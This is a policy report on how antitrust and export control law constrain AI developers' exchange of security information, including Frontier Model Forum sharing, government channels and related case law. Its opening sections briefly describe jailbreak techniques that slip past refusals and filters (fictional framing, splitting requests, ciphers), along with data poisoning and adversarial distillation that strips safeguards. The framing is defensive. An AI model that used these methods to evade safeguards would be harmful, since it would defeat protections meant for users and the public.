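# Antitrust and export control law as limits on the security information AI developers share with one another

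## Security information, how developers share it, and the two laws that apply

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As they test and run these models, the companies gather security information, which is knowledge about AI models' weaknesses, attacks on them and the dangerous things they can do. Much of it would help competitors protect their own models, but two bodies of law limit how freely the companies can share it. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other and agree to do. Export control law restricts who may receive certain technical information, and it can apply even to a conversation between two people in the United States. Neither contains a general exception for information that companies share to make AI safer.

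It is less clear how much useful sharing the two laws prevent in practice. Developers already share some security information, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about both laws (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Most of the main developers are American companies, and the current disputes and proposals mainly concern US law.

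### What one developer can learn that protects another

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) sorts the information its members share into three categories: vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, March 2025).

Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models themselves, and the most familiar are those that jailbreaks exploit. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent, and usually adds filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to do what these safeguards should block. The attacker might present the request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or write it in a cipher that the model can read but the filter cannot. Developers use broadly similar training methods and filters, so a jailbreak that works on one company's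 model may work on another's. To find out, the second company needs the actual prompts, because it can't test a general warning. This category also includes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

Threat information covers who the attackers are, how they get in, and the traces they leave, such as the network addresses they use. Developers now worry a great deal about one threat, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and it has many legitimate uses. For instance, a company may distill its own large model to get a small one that is cheaper to run. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it to a rival's model, at scale and against the rival's terms of use. In a typical campaign, the operator would open many accounts, send the teacher huge numbers of questions,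 store the answers and train the student on them. As Meserole explained to the subcommittee, the student gains the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. If the operator then releases the student openly, anyone can misuse it without being refused.

Distillation fits the FMF's scheme a little awkwardly. The FMF defines threats in terms of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, and its published examples do not include distillation. Someone who pays for an account and then trains a model on the answers has broken the terms of use, but arguably had authorized access, at least at first. The harm is also partly commercial, because the resulting model may compete with the original.

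Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as developing biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously. Suppose one developer finds that its newest model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. If it shares this finding, competitors a few months behind would know what to test for and could prepare safeguards before their own models can do the same.

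### Four test items

The legal answer differs a good deal from one piece of information to the next. Four items cover most of the range:

1. A report of a jailbreak that may work on several companies' models. The report contains the prompts, the model that the testers used and how often the attack succeeded.
2. Account and network indicators of a distillation campaign: email addresses, payment details, network addresses and patterns of questions by which a second company could recognize the same operator. These are also facts about customers, whom both companies may be serving.
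3. An unreleased model's score on a dangerous-capability test. The score warns competitors about what is coming, and it also tells them something about the product that the company is preparing to sell.
4. Model weights or working exploit code. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Exploit code is a program that uses a flaw in software, for instance to break into a computer. Either may be the surest way to let another company reproduce a finding, and either would do serious damage in the wrong hands.

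The first and third items clearly fall within the FMF's categories, and the second probably does. The fourth is mostly outside them. The FMF allows for sharing descriptions of jailbreaks and related "artifacts", but its examples don't include weights.

### Channels between companies

All FMF members signed its March 2025 agreement, under which sharing is voluntary. FMF staff had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and on what the Forum called "necessary legal protections", which its announcement did not describe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, gives more detail. Recipients may use shared information only for nine listed purposes, including improving safeguards, detecting threats and evaluating models, and most of the nine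 are explicitly limited to safety and security. Under such a rule, a company could use a rival's test score to design a better test but not to time a product launch. Members may also use shared information to generate synthetic training data that closes known safety gaps in their models, a purpose that comes close to product development.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. By then, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. The update contains no figures and no example of a particular flaw that a member fixed as a result, and it describes the conduct of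 the companies that support the FMF. A few months earlier an outside group, the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), had called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. Still, the update is decent evidence that six large competitors, with lawyers involved from the start, have found a way to exchange jailbreaks under the law as it stands. It contains nothing on how much they held back or whether the law was the reason.

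Only the six members can use this channel, which excludes xAI, every Chinese developer, universities, and the many companies that build products on other people's models. The FMF announced in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on that expansion.

Independent testers are outside too, although they sometimes know more about a model's weaknesses than the developer's competitors do. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the president of the testing organization METR told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls access to its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements let testers publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but restrict what they can say about the rest. Such an agreement can keep a jailbreak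 report from reaching a competitor even where antitrust and export control law would both permit sharing it.

Companies can also contact each other directly. An email from one security team to another is quick and can reach a company outside the FMF, but it comes without agreed categories, limits on use or routine legal review. Before the agreement existed, the FMF tried a middle way. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, FMF staff helped notify the researchers' counterparts at other member companies. Publication is the simplest channel, but it does not work for information that attackers should not read.

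### Government channels

Two federal channels now operate, but the government designed neither for developers to share jailbreak reports or distillation indicators with one another.

The older channel runs between individual companies and the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Meserole testified in June 2026 that many frontier developers already had voluntary channels of this sort. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration says it has agreed on a safety testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but Johnson reported that it had not published the agreement as of mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the center is allowed to warn one company about what it found in another's model.

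The newer channel is a clearinghouse for software flaws. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. The Treasury houses it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

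Gold Eagle thus deals with flaws that AI models help to find in other software. If Anthropic's model finds a hole in a program that hospitals use, the report belongs in Gold Eagle and might include working exploit code. Jailbreaks, which get a model itself to misbehave, are a different kind of flaw, and the order mentions neither them nor distillation. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm alert *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) noted that the administration had published no guidance on how companies join or how it would keep their submissions confidential. Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help in deciding which flaws to patch first. A senior official told The Record that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of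 2015 makes Gold Eagle possible. That law will lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

A third channel would come closer to what developers need, but it does not appear to have opened. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC, to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Companies in several industries already use such centers to pool warnings about attacks. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the center for the information technology industry, would rather see AI threats go through the centers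 that already exist, as the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* shows. Meserole also advised Congress to build on existing channels.

The White House now also has an AI task force, which on November 12 discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relying on Reuters, described possible approaches but no adopted rule. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency with the most experience running such exchanges, has been absent from public discussion of the task force.

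Companies outside AI have similar legal worries, and the government has not always eased them. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced the council in which infrastructure companies and officials discussed threats. The old council gave participants liability protections so that executives could talk about incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The new council lacks those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

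### Why antitrust law and export control law apply

Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing, so that buyers get better products at lower prices. Its central provision in the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute violations, and private parties harmed by them can sue for three times their losses. Competitors who know each other's plans can compete less hard without openly agreeing to, so when they exchange business or technical information, courts look at how the exchange affects competition. A safety purpose can count in the exchange's favor but does not exempt it from the law. FMF members compete for many of the same customers, and some security information has commercial value. A company that learns a rival's unreleased test score may feel less pressure to release its own model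 quickly. Two companies that compare lists of suspicious accounts may end up refusing the same customers.

Export control law serves national security and foreign policy by keeping goods and knowledge with military value from people and governments that might use them against the United States. For civilian items that also have military uses, the main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, and an export doesn't require a sale or a shipment. An email to a colleague in London can be an export, and so can a conversation inside the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a visiting researcher who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence, the EAR treat this as a "deemed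 export" to India. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so a message to a rival's security team may well reach one. Much technical information needs no license for most destinations, and the sender's good intentions matter less than what the information is and who receives it. The government can also tighten the rules at short notice. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline until the administration relaxed the order some weeks later.

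## When exchanging information with a competitor breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies when one developer sends another a jailbreak report, just as it would if the developer sent a price list. No court appears to have ruled yet on an exchange of AI security information, so lawyers have to reason from cases about information exchanges among sellers of cardboard boxes, plasterboard and turkey, and among oil companies about salaries. To win under section 1, a plaintiff must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

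### What counts as an agreement

An agreement can be informal and irregular. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the defendants were 18 cardboard box makers that together accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. One would ask a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the competitor usually answered, expecting the same in return. They followed no schedule, promised each other nothing about their own prices, and could stop whenever they liked. The Court still found enough joint action for section 1, because a company that asked for and received a price was affirming its willingness to supply one.

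By that standard, the six FMF members plainly have an agreement, since they signed one. Two security teams that regularly answer each other's questions probably have one too. A single unsolicited warning is harder to classify. A company that emails a rival about a jailbreak without requesting or expecting anything in return has arguably acted alone, as has a company that publishes its findings.

But the FMF members have agreed only to exchange information. An agreement on prices or output would be much more serious, and courts would judge it by a different test.

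### The per se rule and the rule of reason

The per se rule covers a small group of agreements that almost always reduce competition, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement doesn't have to show that prices rose, and it is no defense that the prices were fair. The agreement is illegal even if the companies were wrong to think they could affect the market.

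Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which they examine the market to determine how the agreement affected competition. The burden of proof shifts between the parties, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The plaintiff must first prove that the agreement had a substantial anticompetitive effect that harmed consumers. It can do so directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by proving that the defendants had market power and offering some evidence that the agreement harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also helped competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

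If a customer sued over an exchange of jailbreaks and managed to prove an anticompetitive effect, the developers would answer that sharing lets them find flaws sooner, avoid repeating each other's tests and sell models that are harder to abuse. Better products at lower cost are benefits to competition, and a court is more likely to accept them as a justification than an appeal to public safety alone. The customer might then ask why the reports had to name the model's buyers, or why sales staff could read them. The FMF's limits on how members may use shared information would help the developers respond, if members follow them.

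The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". These include anything that violates the Sherman Act and some conduct that does not. For example, if one company invites a rival to raise prices and the rival ignores it, there is no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply, but the FTC can still act. The FTC has also used section 5 against exchanges of business plans. In 2013 it accused the hair-restoration company Bosley of exchanging confidential information with a rival, Hair Club, through their chief executives, including future products, price floors and discounts. The FTC challenged the exchange itself, and Bosley settled. An AI executive who told a counterpart at a rival what the company's next model would do and when it would be released would be sharing similar information.

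### Evidence of a hidden agreement, or a violation in itself

An exchange of information can create liability in two ways. Most often, plaintiffs use it as evidence of a hidden agreement, usually to fix prices. Conspirators rarely write down their terms, so a plaintiff typically shows that competitors acted alike and were in contact at the time. If a jury infers price fixing from this, the per se rule applies. Alternatively, a plaintiff can challenge the exchange itself for weakening competition, without claiming that anyone agreed on a price. Courts now judge this second kind of claim under the rule of reason.

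The Supreme Court took some time to make that clear. In 1969 it ruled against a group of box makers that had exchanged prices, even though they did not resemble a typical cartel. Prices were falling, and the number of manufacturers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. The Court concluded that the exchange had kept prices steadier than open competition would have, because a box maker that learned a competitor's price usually matched it. Parts of the majority opinion read almost like a per se rule against exchanging prices. Justice Fortas joined the opinion but denied that it created such a rule, and pointed to evidence that prices had dropped sharply in some periods when companies stopped exchanging them. Three dissenters thought the government had not proved its case, partly because anyone with $50,000 to $75,000 could start making boxes.

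In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978), makers of plasterboard had called each other to check what a competitor was offering a particular customer. They said they did this to comply with a federal law that restricts price discrimination but lets a seller match a rival's lower price in good faith. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the calls from the Sherman Act. It also said that exchanges of information are not illegal per se, since some make markets work better, and that their effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. This gives AI developers some reassurance, but the ruling suggests that a respectable reason for sharing information does not by itself exempt them from the Act.

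Judge Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001) confirmed that exchanging information can violate section 1 even without an agreement on prices or wages. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that oil companies had used shared salary data to hold down pay. The companies sent their figures to a consulting firm, which compiled them and returned the results several times a year. According to the complaint, a company could ask for data drawn from as few as three competitors. The appeals court let the suit proceed, deciding only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

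The turkey case involved both kinds of claim. Grocers, restaurants and other buyers accused the country's largest turkey producers of cutting supply together between 2008 and 2013. They also challenged the producers' exchange of information through Agri Stats, a company that collects data from meat processors and sells reports back to them. In July 2026 Judge Sunil Harjani ruled on the claims against five of the producers. The buyers had no witness to an agreement and no document setting one out, but they had emails between competitors about supply cuts and internal emails about conversations with competitors. For three producers (Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage), the judge found this evidence strong enough to send the price-fixing claim to trial. The information-exchange claim failed against all five because the buyers could not show that the producers had used the reports in a way that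 harmed competition.

Judge Harjani also rejected some buyers' argument that Agri Stats was the hub of a conspiracy linking the producers. Buying the same reports and being able to see who else subscribed did not mean that the producers had agreed with each other to raise prices. Membership in the FMF presumably wouldn't prove an agreement either. Candid emails among its members could be a greater legal risk than the formal reports they exchange. If three developers discussed a worrying test result and then all postponed their next models by a month, each might have decided alone, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read all their messages for evidence of an agreement.

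### The Agri Stats cases

The Justice Department had brought its own case against Agri Stats in 2023, and six states joined it. The government challenged the information exchange itself, without claiming that the processors had fixed prices. Federal agencies have rarely done this, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Agri Stats took prices, output and costs directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them, and returned detailed comparisons. Its weekly reports contained data only 6 to 13 days old. For instance, a chicken producer could see that it ranked fifth of six on the price of a particular cut and how much more it would earn at the national average. Buyers such as grocery chains could not buy the reports.

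According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the government's expert, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices on products that Agri Stats' reports marked as cheap as to lower prices on those marked as expensive. In an ordinary competitive market, the two should happen at about the same rate. Rysman also estimated that after private lawsuits led Agri Stats to stop reporting on pork and turkey, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, adjusting for other influences. No court tested these estimates at trial. In February 2026 a judge refused to decide the case without a trial, finding that "numerous fact issues remain", as quoted in MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026), but the parties settled in May, just before the trial.

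Under the proposed settlement, Agri Stats must stop distributing its sales reports and any nonpublic prices. Other data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if it reflects production decisions, and most of the reports must be available to any interested buyer. The government's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, similarly barred the software from using competitors' pricing information when it makes a recommendation.

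Judges have treated Agri Stats's reports inconsistently. In private suits, the claim against the exchange failed over chicken in 2023 and turkey in 2026, but survived over pork in 2025. Much depended on what the plaintiffs could prove. The pork buyers had evidence that processors tried to work out whose data they were looking at, and succeeded an estimated 60% of the time. The turkey buyers had little evidence of this kind, gave the claim only five pages of a sixty-page brief, and failed to explain how their own experts' price analysis applied to it. This would worry a lawyer advising an AI company, because whether an exchange survives a lawsuit may depend on how its members later used the information and how well the lawyers argue the case.

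In another case, a federal court has let buyers proceed against four frozen potato processors and the data company Circana, as Potato News Today's *U.S. frozen potato antitrust case advances as court examines pricing* (2026) reported in October. The buyers allege that the processors coordinated price increases and exchanged sensitive information through a service called PotatoTrack. The defendants dispute this. Circana and Agri Stats are both intermediaries, so an organization that runs an exchange can itself become a defendant.

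### What makes an exchange risky

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaborations in late 2024, so the Agri Stats statement is now one of the better guides to the Justice Department's current thinking. Its central idea is that sharing information becomes dangerous when it lets companies observe each other's strategic choices. A company that expects rivals to see and match a price cut at once has less reason to make it. Companies that have already agreed to fix prices can use the same information to catch one that cheats on the agreement.

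Information about prices, output and costs is the most sensitive, but technical information can matter too. In a statement about meat plants, the Justice Department noted that when competitors learn each other's efficient methods, the weaker ones improve, but everyone has less reason to invest in innovations that rivals can quickly copy. This argument applies at least as well to training methods for frontier models. It applies much less to jailbreaks, because they are failures in a company's model rather than something the company sells.

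Older information is usually safer, because companies can't use it to react to what a rival is doing now, but no fixed age is safe in every case. The Justice Department gives the example of contracts renewed only once or twice a year, for which data several months old may still describe the current market. A test score for an unreleased model is far more sensitive than old data, because it describes a product that customers can't yet buy. Much of that sensitivity disappears once the company publishes the score at launch.

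Aggregation hides individual companies' data only if the group is large enough. If a national average covers only two turkey producers, each can work out the other's price. Similarly, if the FMF circulated the average score of the two member developers that had run a certain biology test, each could work out the other's result. Even an average of all six members might reveal a good deal to a company that knew roughly how the others were doing.

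It also matters who can see the information. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called it a "significant red flag" when companies keep data from the wider market but share it with their closest competitors. Security information is almost always shared this way. A developer tells its rivals about an unfixed jailbreak but keeps the prompts from everyone else because some people would use them. That is a much better reason for secrecy than the meat processors had. Customers may still lose useful information, since a bank choosing between two models would like to know which is easier to jailbreak. Publishing a summary after the fix would partly address this objection.

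Reliable data raises a similar problem. In its case against Agri Stats, the Justice Department objected to the company's audits of processors' data because competitors act more readily on figures they trust. Security teams need reliable reports for a different purpose, and a court would have to examine how recipients used them.

Finally, courts consider market structure. Exchanging information does more harm where a few sellers dominate and their products are alike, as with cardboard boxes. Agri Stats's subscribers produced over 95% of US broiler chicken from 2007 to 2021, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). Frontier AI also has few sellers, and entering the market costs far more than it did for boxes. But AI products are less alike, and companies compete heavily on what their models can do and how soon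 they release them. Information about future capabilities could therefore be as sensitive in AI as price lists are in other industries.

### Applying the factors to the test items

The jailbreak report (item 1) carries the least risk. Its prompts and success rates reveal a weakness in a model but nothing about the company's plans for selling it, so it is hard to see how a competitor could use them to raise prices or relax its own efforts. The only slightly sensitive detail is the name of the tested model, if the company has not announced it, and the report can usually omit that.

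Indicators of a distillation campaign (item 2) are a harder case, because they identify customers. If two companies compare long lists of suspicious accounts, each learns who buys from the other, including many buyers who have done nothing wrong. A 1925 U.S. Supreme Court decision gives the companies some support. Cement makers in the 1920s sold at fixed prices for particular construction jobs, and contractors could cheat by ordering more cement than a job needed to get the extra at the favorable price. The manufacturers exchanged details about specific customers to catch this, and the Court allowed it. In 1969 the Court treated that protection against fraud as the "controlling circumstance" that distinguished the cement makers from the box makers.

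A distillation operator who opens accounts under false names is also obtaining something by deceit. The analogy is weaker for a customer who used a real name and broke only the terms of use. Companies could strengthen their legal position by sharing information only about accounts they have investigated, and converting email addresses into one-way codes before comparing them. The recipient would then recognize accounts it already had and learn little about the rest. Whether the companies may act together against those accounts is a separate question.

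The unreleased test score (item 3) is the most sensitive of the three. A developer that learns a rival's next model performs far better than its own on a test of hacking ability can prepare safeguards, but it can also infer how good the rival's coding product will be and adjust its own launch or prices. A less precise warning would often provide most of the safety benefit. The rival could say that frontier models are about to pass a certain danger threshold and describe the test, without giving the score or the model's name. Because there are so few developers, the others might still guess the source, so it would also help to limit the warning to staff who have no say in pricing or releases.

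Even in a jailbreak report, a careless sentence can raise an antitrust problem. The following additions are invented, but an engineer might write any of them without thinking about antitrust law.

| Sentence in the report | What a competitor could do with it | What the recipient needs for security |
|---|---|---|
| "We have to fix this before the launch on March 3." | Time its own launch, or delay a price cut until it has to respond | How urgent the flaw is |
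| "At our new bulk rate, the attack costs $400." | Match a discount that the company has not announced | How many queries the attack takes |
| "We found it while testing for a large hospital chain," with the name | Bid for the contract, or decide to leave that customer alone | What kind of use exposed the flaw |
| "The next training run uses twice the computing power and should solve it." | Speed up or relax its own research | Whether the attack works on current models |

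One such sentence would not make the whole exchange illegal, but a plaintiff could quote it. A pattern of such sentences could support a claim that the developers were also using the security channel to exchange business information.

### Who can sue, and what they can win

The Justice Department can bring civil cases under section 1, in which it usually asks for a court order to stop or change the conduct. It can also prosecute, with fines of up to $100 million for a company, or more in some cases, and up to ten years in prison for individuals. In practice it reserves criminal charges for price fixing and similar per se offenses. The plasterboard case also established that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. An engineer who sends a jailbreak to a rival's security team is therefore very unlikely to be prosecuted.

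The FTC can use section 5 of the FTC Act to order a company to stop an unlawful exchange, but private parties can't enforce that section. State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law, including for damages on behalf of their residents, and most states also have their own antitrust laws.

Companies probably worry more about private lawsuits than about government enforcement. Anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation can sue for triple damages, plus attorney's fees. Customers who bought through an intermediary generally can't recover damages under federal law, but many states let them sue. Defendants are jointly liable, so one company may have to pay for the harm that all of them caused, less whatever the others paid to settle. It has no right under federal law to make the others contribute.

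Suppose five developers together sell $50 billion of access to their models in a year, and business customers claim that an exchange of information kept prices 1% too high. The claimed loss is $500 million, or $1.5 billion after trebling, and any one of the five could owe nearly all of it. Even if a cautious lawyer puts the chance of losing at only 1%, the expected cost to that developer is about $15 million, but much of the benefit of sending a jailbreak report goes to the competitor that receives it and to the public.

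Even a company that wins can spend years in court. The turkey suit dates from 2019, and by July 2026 the court's file had passed 178,000 pages. Two of the five producers in that month's ruling, Foster Farms and Perdue, won completely. Several others had already settled, and PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reported in November that a judge had approved about $90 million in settlements. Martin's *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (2026) quotes consumers' lawyers in the chicken litigation, who spoke of "10 years of complex litigation" when they sought approval for their settlement with Agri Stats. Such cases can pay well for the lawyers who bring them. Tyson settled one group of pork claims for $48 million, and the judge awarded nearly $16 million of it in attorney's fees, according to Law360's *Tyson, Pork Buyers Get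 Final OK For $48M Pork Price-Fix Deal*.

A company's lawyers also have more reason to block an exchange than to approve it, because they have to answer for an approval that leads to a lawsuit, while few people will ever notice a warning they stopped. Government reassurance helps only in part. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a statement of how federal agencies intend to enforce the law does not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. Even an antitrust expert who told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that AI safety cooperation needs no exemption conceded that going without one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct" (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

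Sharing ordinary security information is probably less risky than the meat cases suggest. The defendants in those cases exchanged production and pricing data, or discussed supply cuts, and buyers could point to price increases. A customer who sued over jailbreak prompts would struggle to explain how the exchange had cost it anything, and a court could dismiss the case before the expensive search through company files began. Even the 1% in the example is probably far too high for a plain jailbreak report, though this is less certain for unreleased test scores.

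### The European Union

American developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain that a single disclosure can be enough to break Article 101. If a company receives a competitor's sensitive plans and stays in the market, the authorities presume that it took them into account, unless it publicly distanced itself from the disclosure or reported it.

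Some exchanges are restrictions "by object", so the Commission need not prove any actual effect on the market. The guidelines include exchanges about future prices and about future product characteristics that matter to consumers. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed, in a case about Portuguese banks, that an exchange can be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel. European law is stricter here than American law, which requires a plaintiff who challenges the exchange alone to prove harm. Sharing a jailbreak report would probably raise little concern in either system, but sharing an unreleased model's test score looks riskier in Europe.

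Companies can defend an exchange under Article 101(3) if they can prove that it produces real efficiencies, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The guidelines suggest precautions such as having a small separate team or an outside trustee handle the information. Private plaintiffs in Europe recover their actual losses rather than triple damages, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

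In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over meetings at which they and Daimler had discussed technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies exchanged sensitive information, including the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and agreed not to compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted that carmakers may cooperate on technology, and sent them a letter explaining which parts of their discussions had raised no competition concerns.

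## Where sharing information becomes acting together

A developer that receives a warning about an attack can still decide how to respond. If it agrees on a response with the company that sent the warning, both give up some of that freedom, and antitrust law is much stricter about such agreements than about the warning itself. In the 1925 cement case, the U.S. Supreme Court let manufacturers warn each other about dishonest contractors. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers around Fresno, California, had allegedly agreed to stop selling to shops on credit, and the Court held that such an agreement is illegal per se. A wholesaler that only warned another about a shop's unpaid bills would have faced much less legal risk.

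The line can be hard to find because companies that learn the same facts often react in the same way. Similar behavior alone does not prove an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that rested on the parallel conduct of telephone companies. Plaintiffs need something more, such as a message proposing a joint response, or a step that would have made business sense for one company only if its rivals took it too.

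### Sharing indicators while each company decides alone

Suppose a developer traces a distillation campaign to 4,000 accounts, most of which belong to one reseller, a company that buys access to models in bulk and sells it on. The developer sends the indicators to four competitors. Each searches its own records, finds some of the accounts and closes those that broke its terms of use. A court would judge the exchange under the rule of reason, and the closures would involve no agreement. Each company has a good reason to act alone, even if all five act in the same week, because distillation hurts a company whatever its rivals do.

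A careless reply such as "We'll cut off the reseller on Friday if you do" could change this, because it proposes an agreement. If all five then cut off the reseller on Friday, a jury could infer that they accepted. A safer reply would state only what the company found in its own records. Each company should also record its evidence and reasons at the time, so it can later show that it would have closed the accounts anyway.

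### A common blocklist

If the five companies promise each other to refuse every account and reseller on a shared list, antitrust lawyers would call it a group boycott, which is a joint refusal by competitors to deal with someone. The closest precedent is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers wanted to stop cheap copies of their designs, so they agreed not to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The Supreme Court condemned the scheme and said it would have done so even if the copying had been unlawful. This is a problem for AI developers because a blocklist against distillation also aims to stop copying, and the copier's breach of contract may not justify a boycott either.

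The Court has since narrowed the per se rule for boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it applied the rule of reason to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It reserved per se treatment mainly for groups that have market power or control something rivals need to compete, and whose conduct has no plausible efficiency justification. The frontier developers may well have that kind of control, although a blocked customer can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Preventing fraud is at least a plausible efficiency justification.

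A list confined to accounts that used false identities would therefore probably be judged under the rule of reason. The risk of per se treatment is greater if the list names a competing AI laboratory or a reseller with many honest customers, and greater still if the companies punish a member that keeps serving someone on it. They can reduce this risk by making the list purely advisory, because a member that is free to ignore an entry, and sometimes does, has received information without promising to act on it.

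### A common rule on access

Developers might instead agree on a general rule. For example, they could all limit their models' most powerful hacking abilities to vetted security teams, or require proof of identity from anyone who wants help with certain kinds of biology. Such a rule doesn't name specific customers, but anyone who fails the test loses access to those capabilities from every developer in the agreement. The agreement could count as a boycott of those customers or a restriction on output.

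The companies would face less antitrust risk if an open standards body wrote the rule. Courts generally judge such standards under the rule of reason, and a federal statute requires that test for qualifying standards organizations, as Felstead notes. But the statute protects only the organization, not the companies that take part in it. One of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 thought a standards organization could deal with AI safety concerns within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

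In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced a new competitor, plastic pipe. A private fire-safety association was about to vote on whether to allow it in a widely adopted electrical code. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. They argued that plastic pipe was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused to shield the largest steel pipe maker from antitrust liability. AI developers could do something similar by requiring controls that only a company running models on its own servers can apply. Such controls might be a sensible precaution against misuse, but requiring them would also shut out competitors that release their models openly.

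The per se rule is unlikely to apply to a voluntary standard for checking identities. There is a real danger that it will apply when developers bind themselves to refuse a whole class of customers with little connection to the risk, or use the standard to divide customers among themselves.

### An agreed delay

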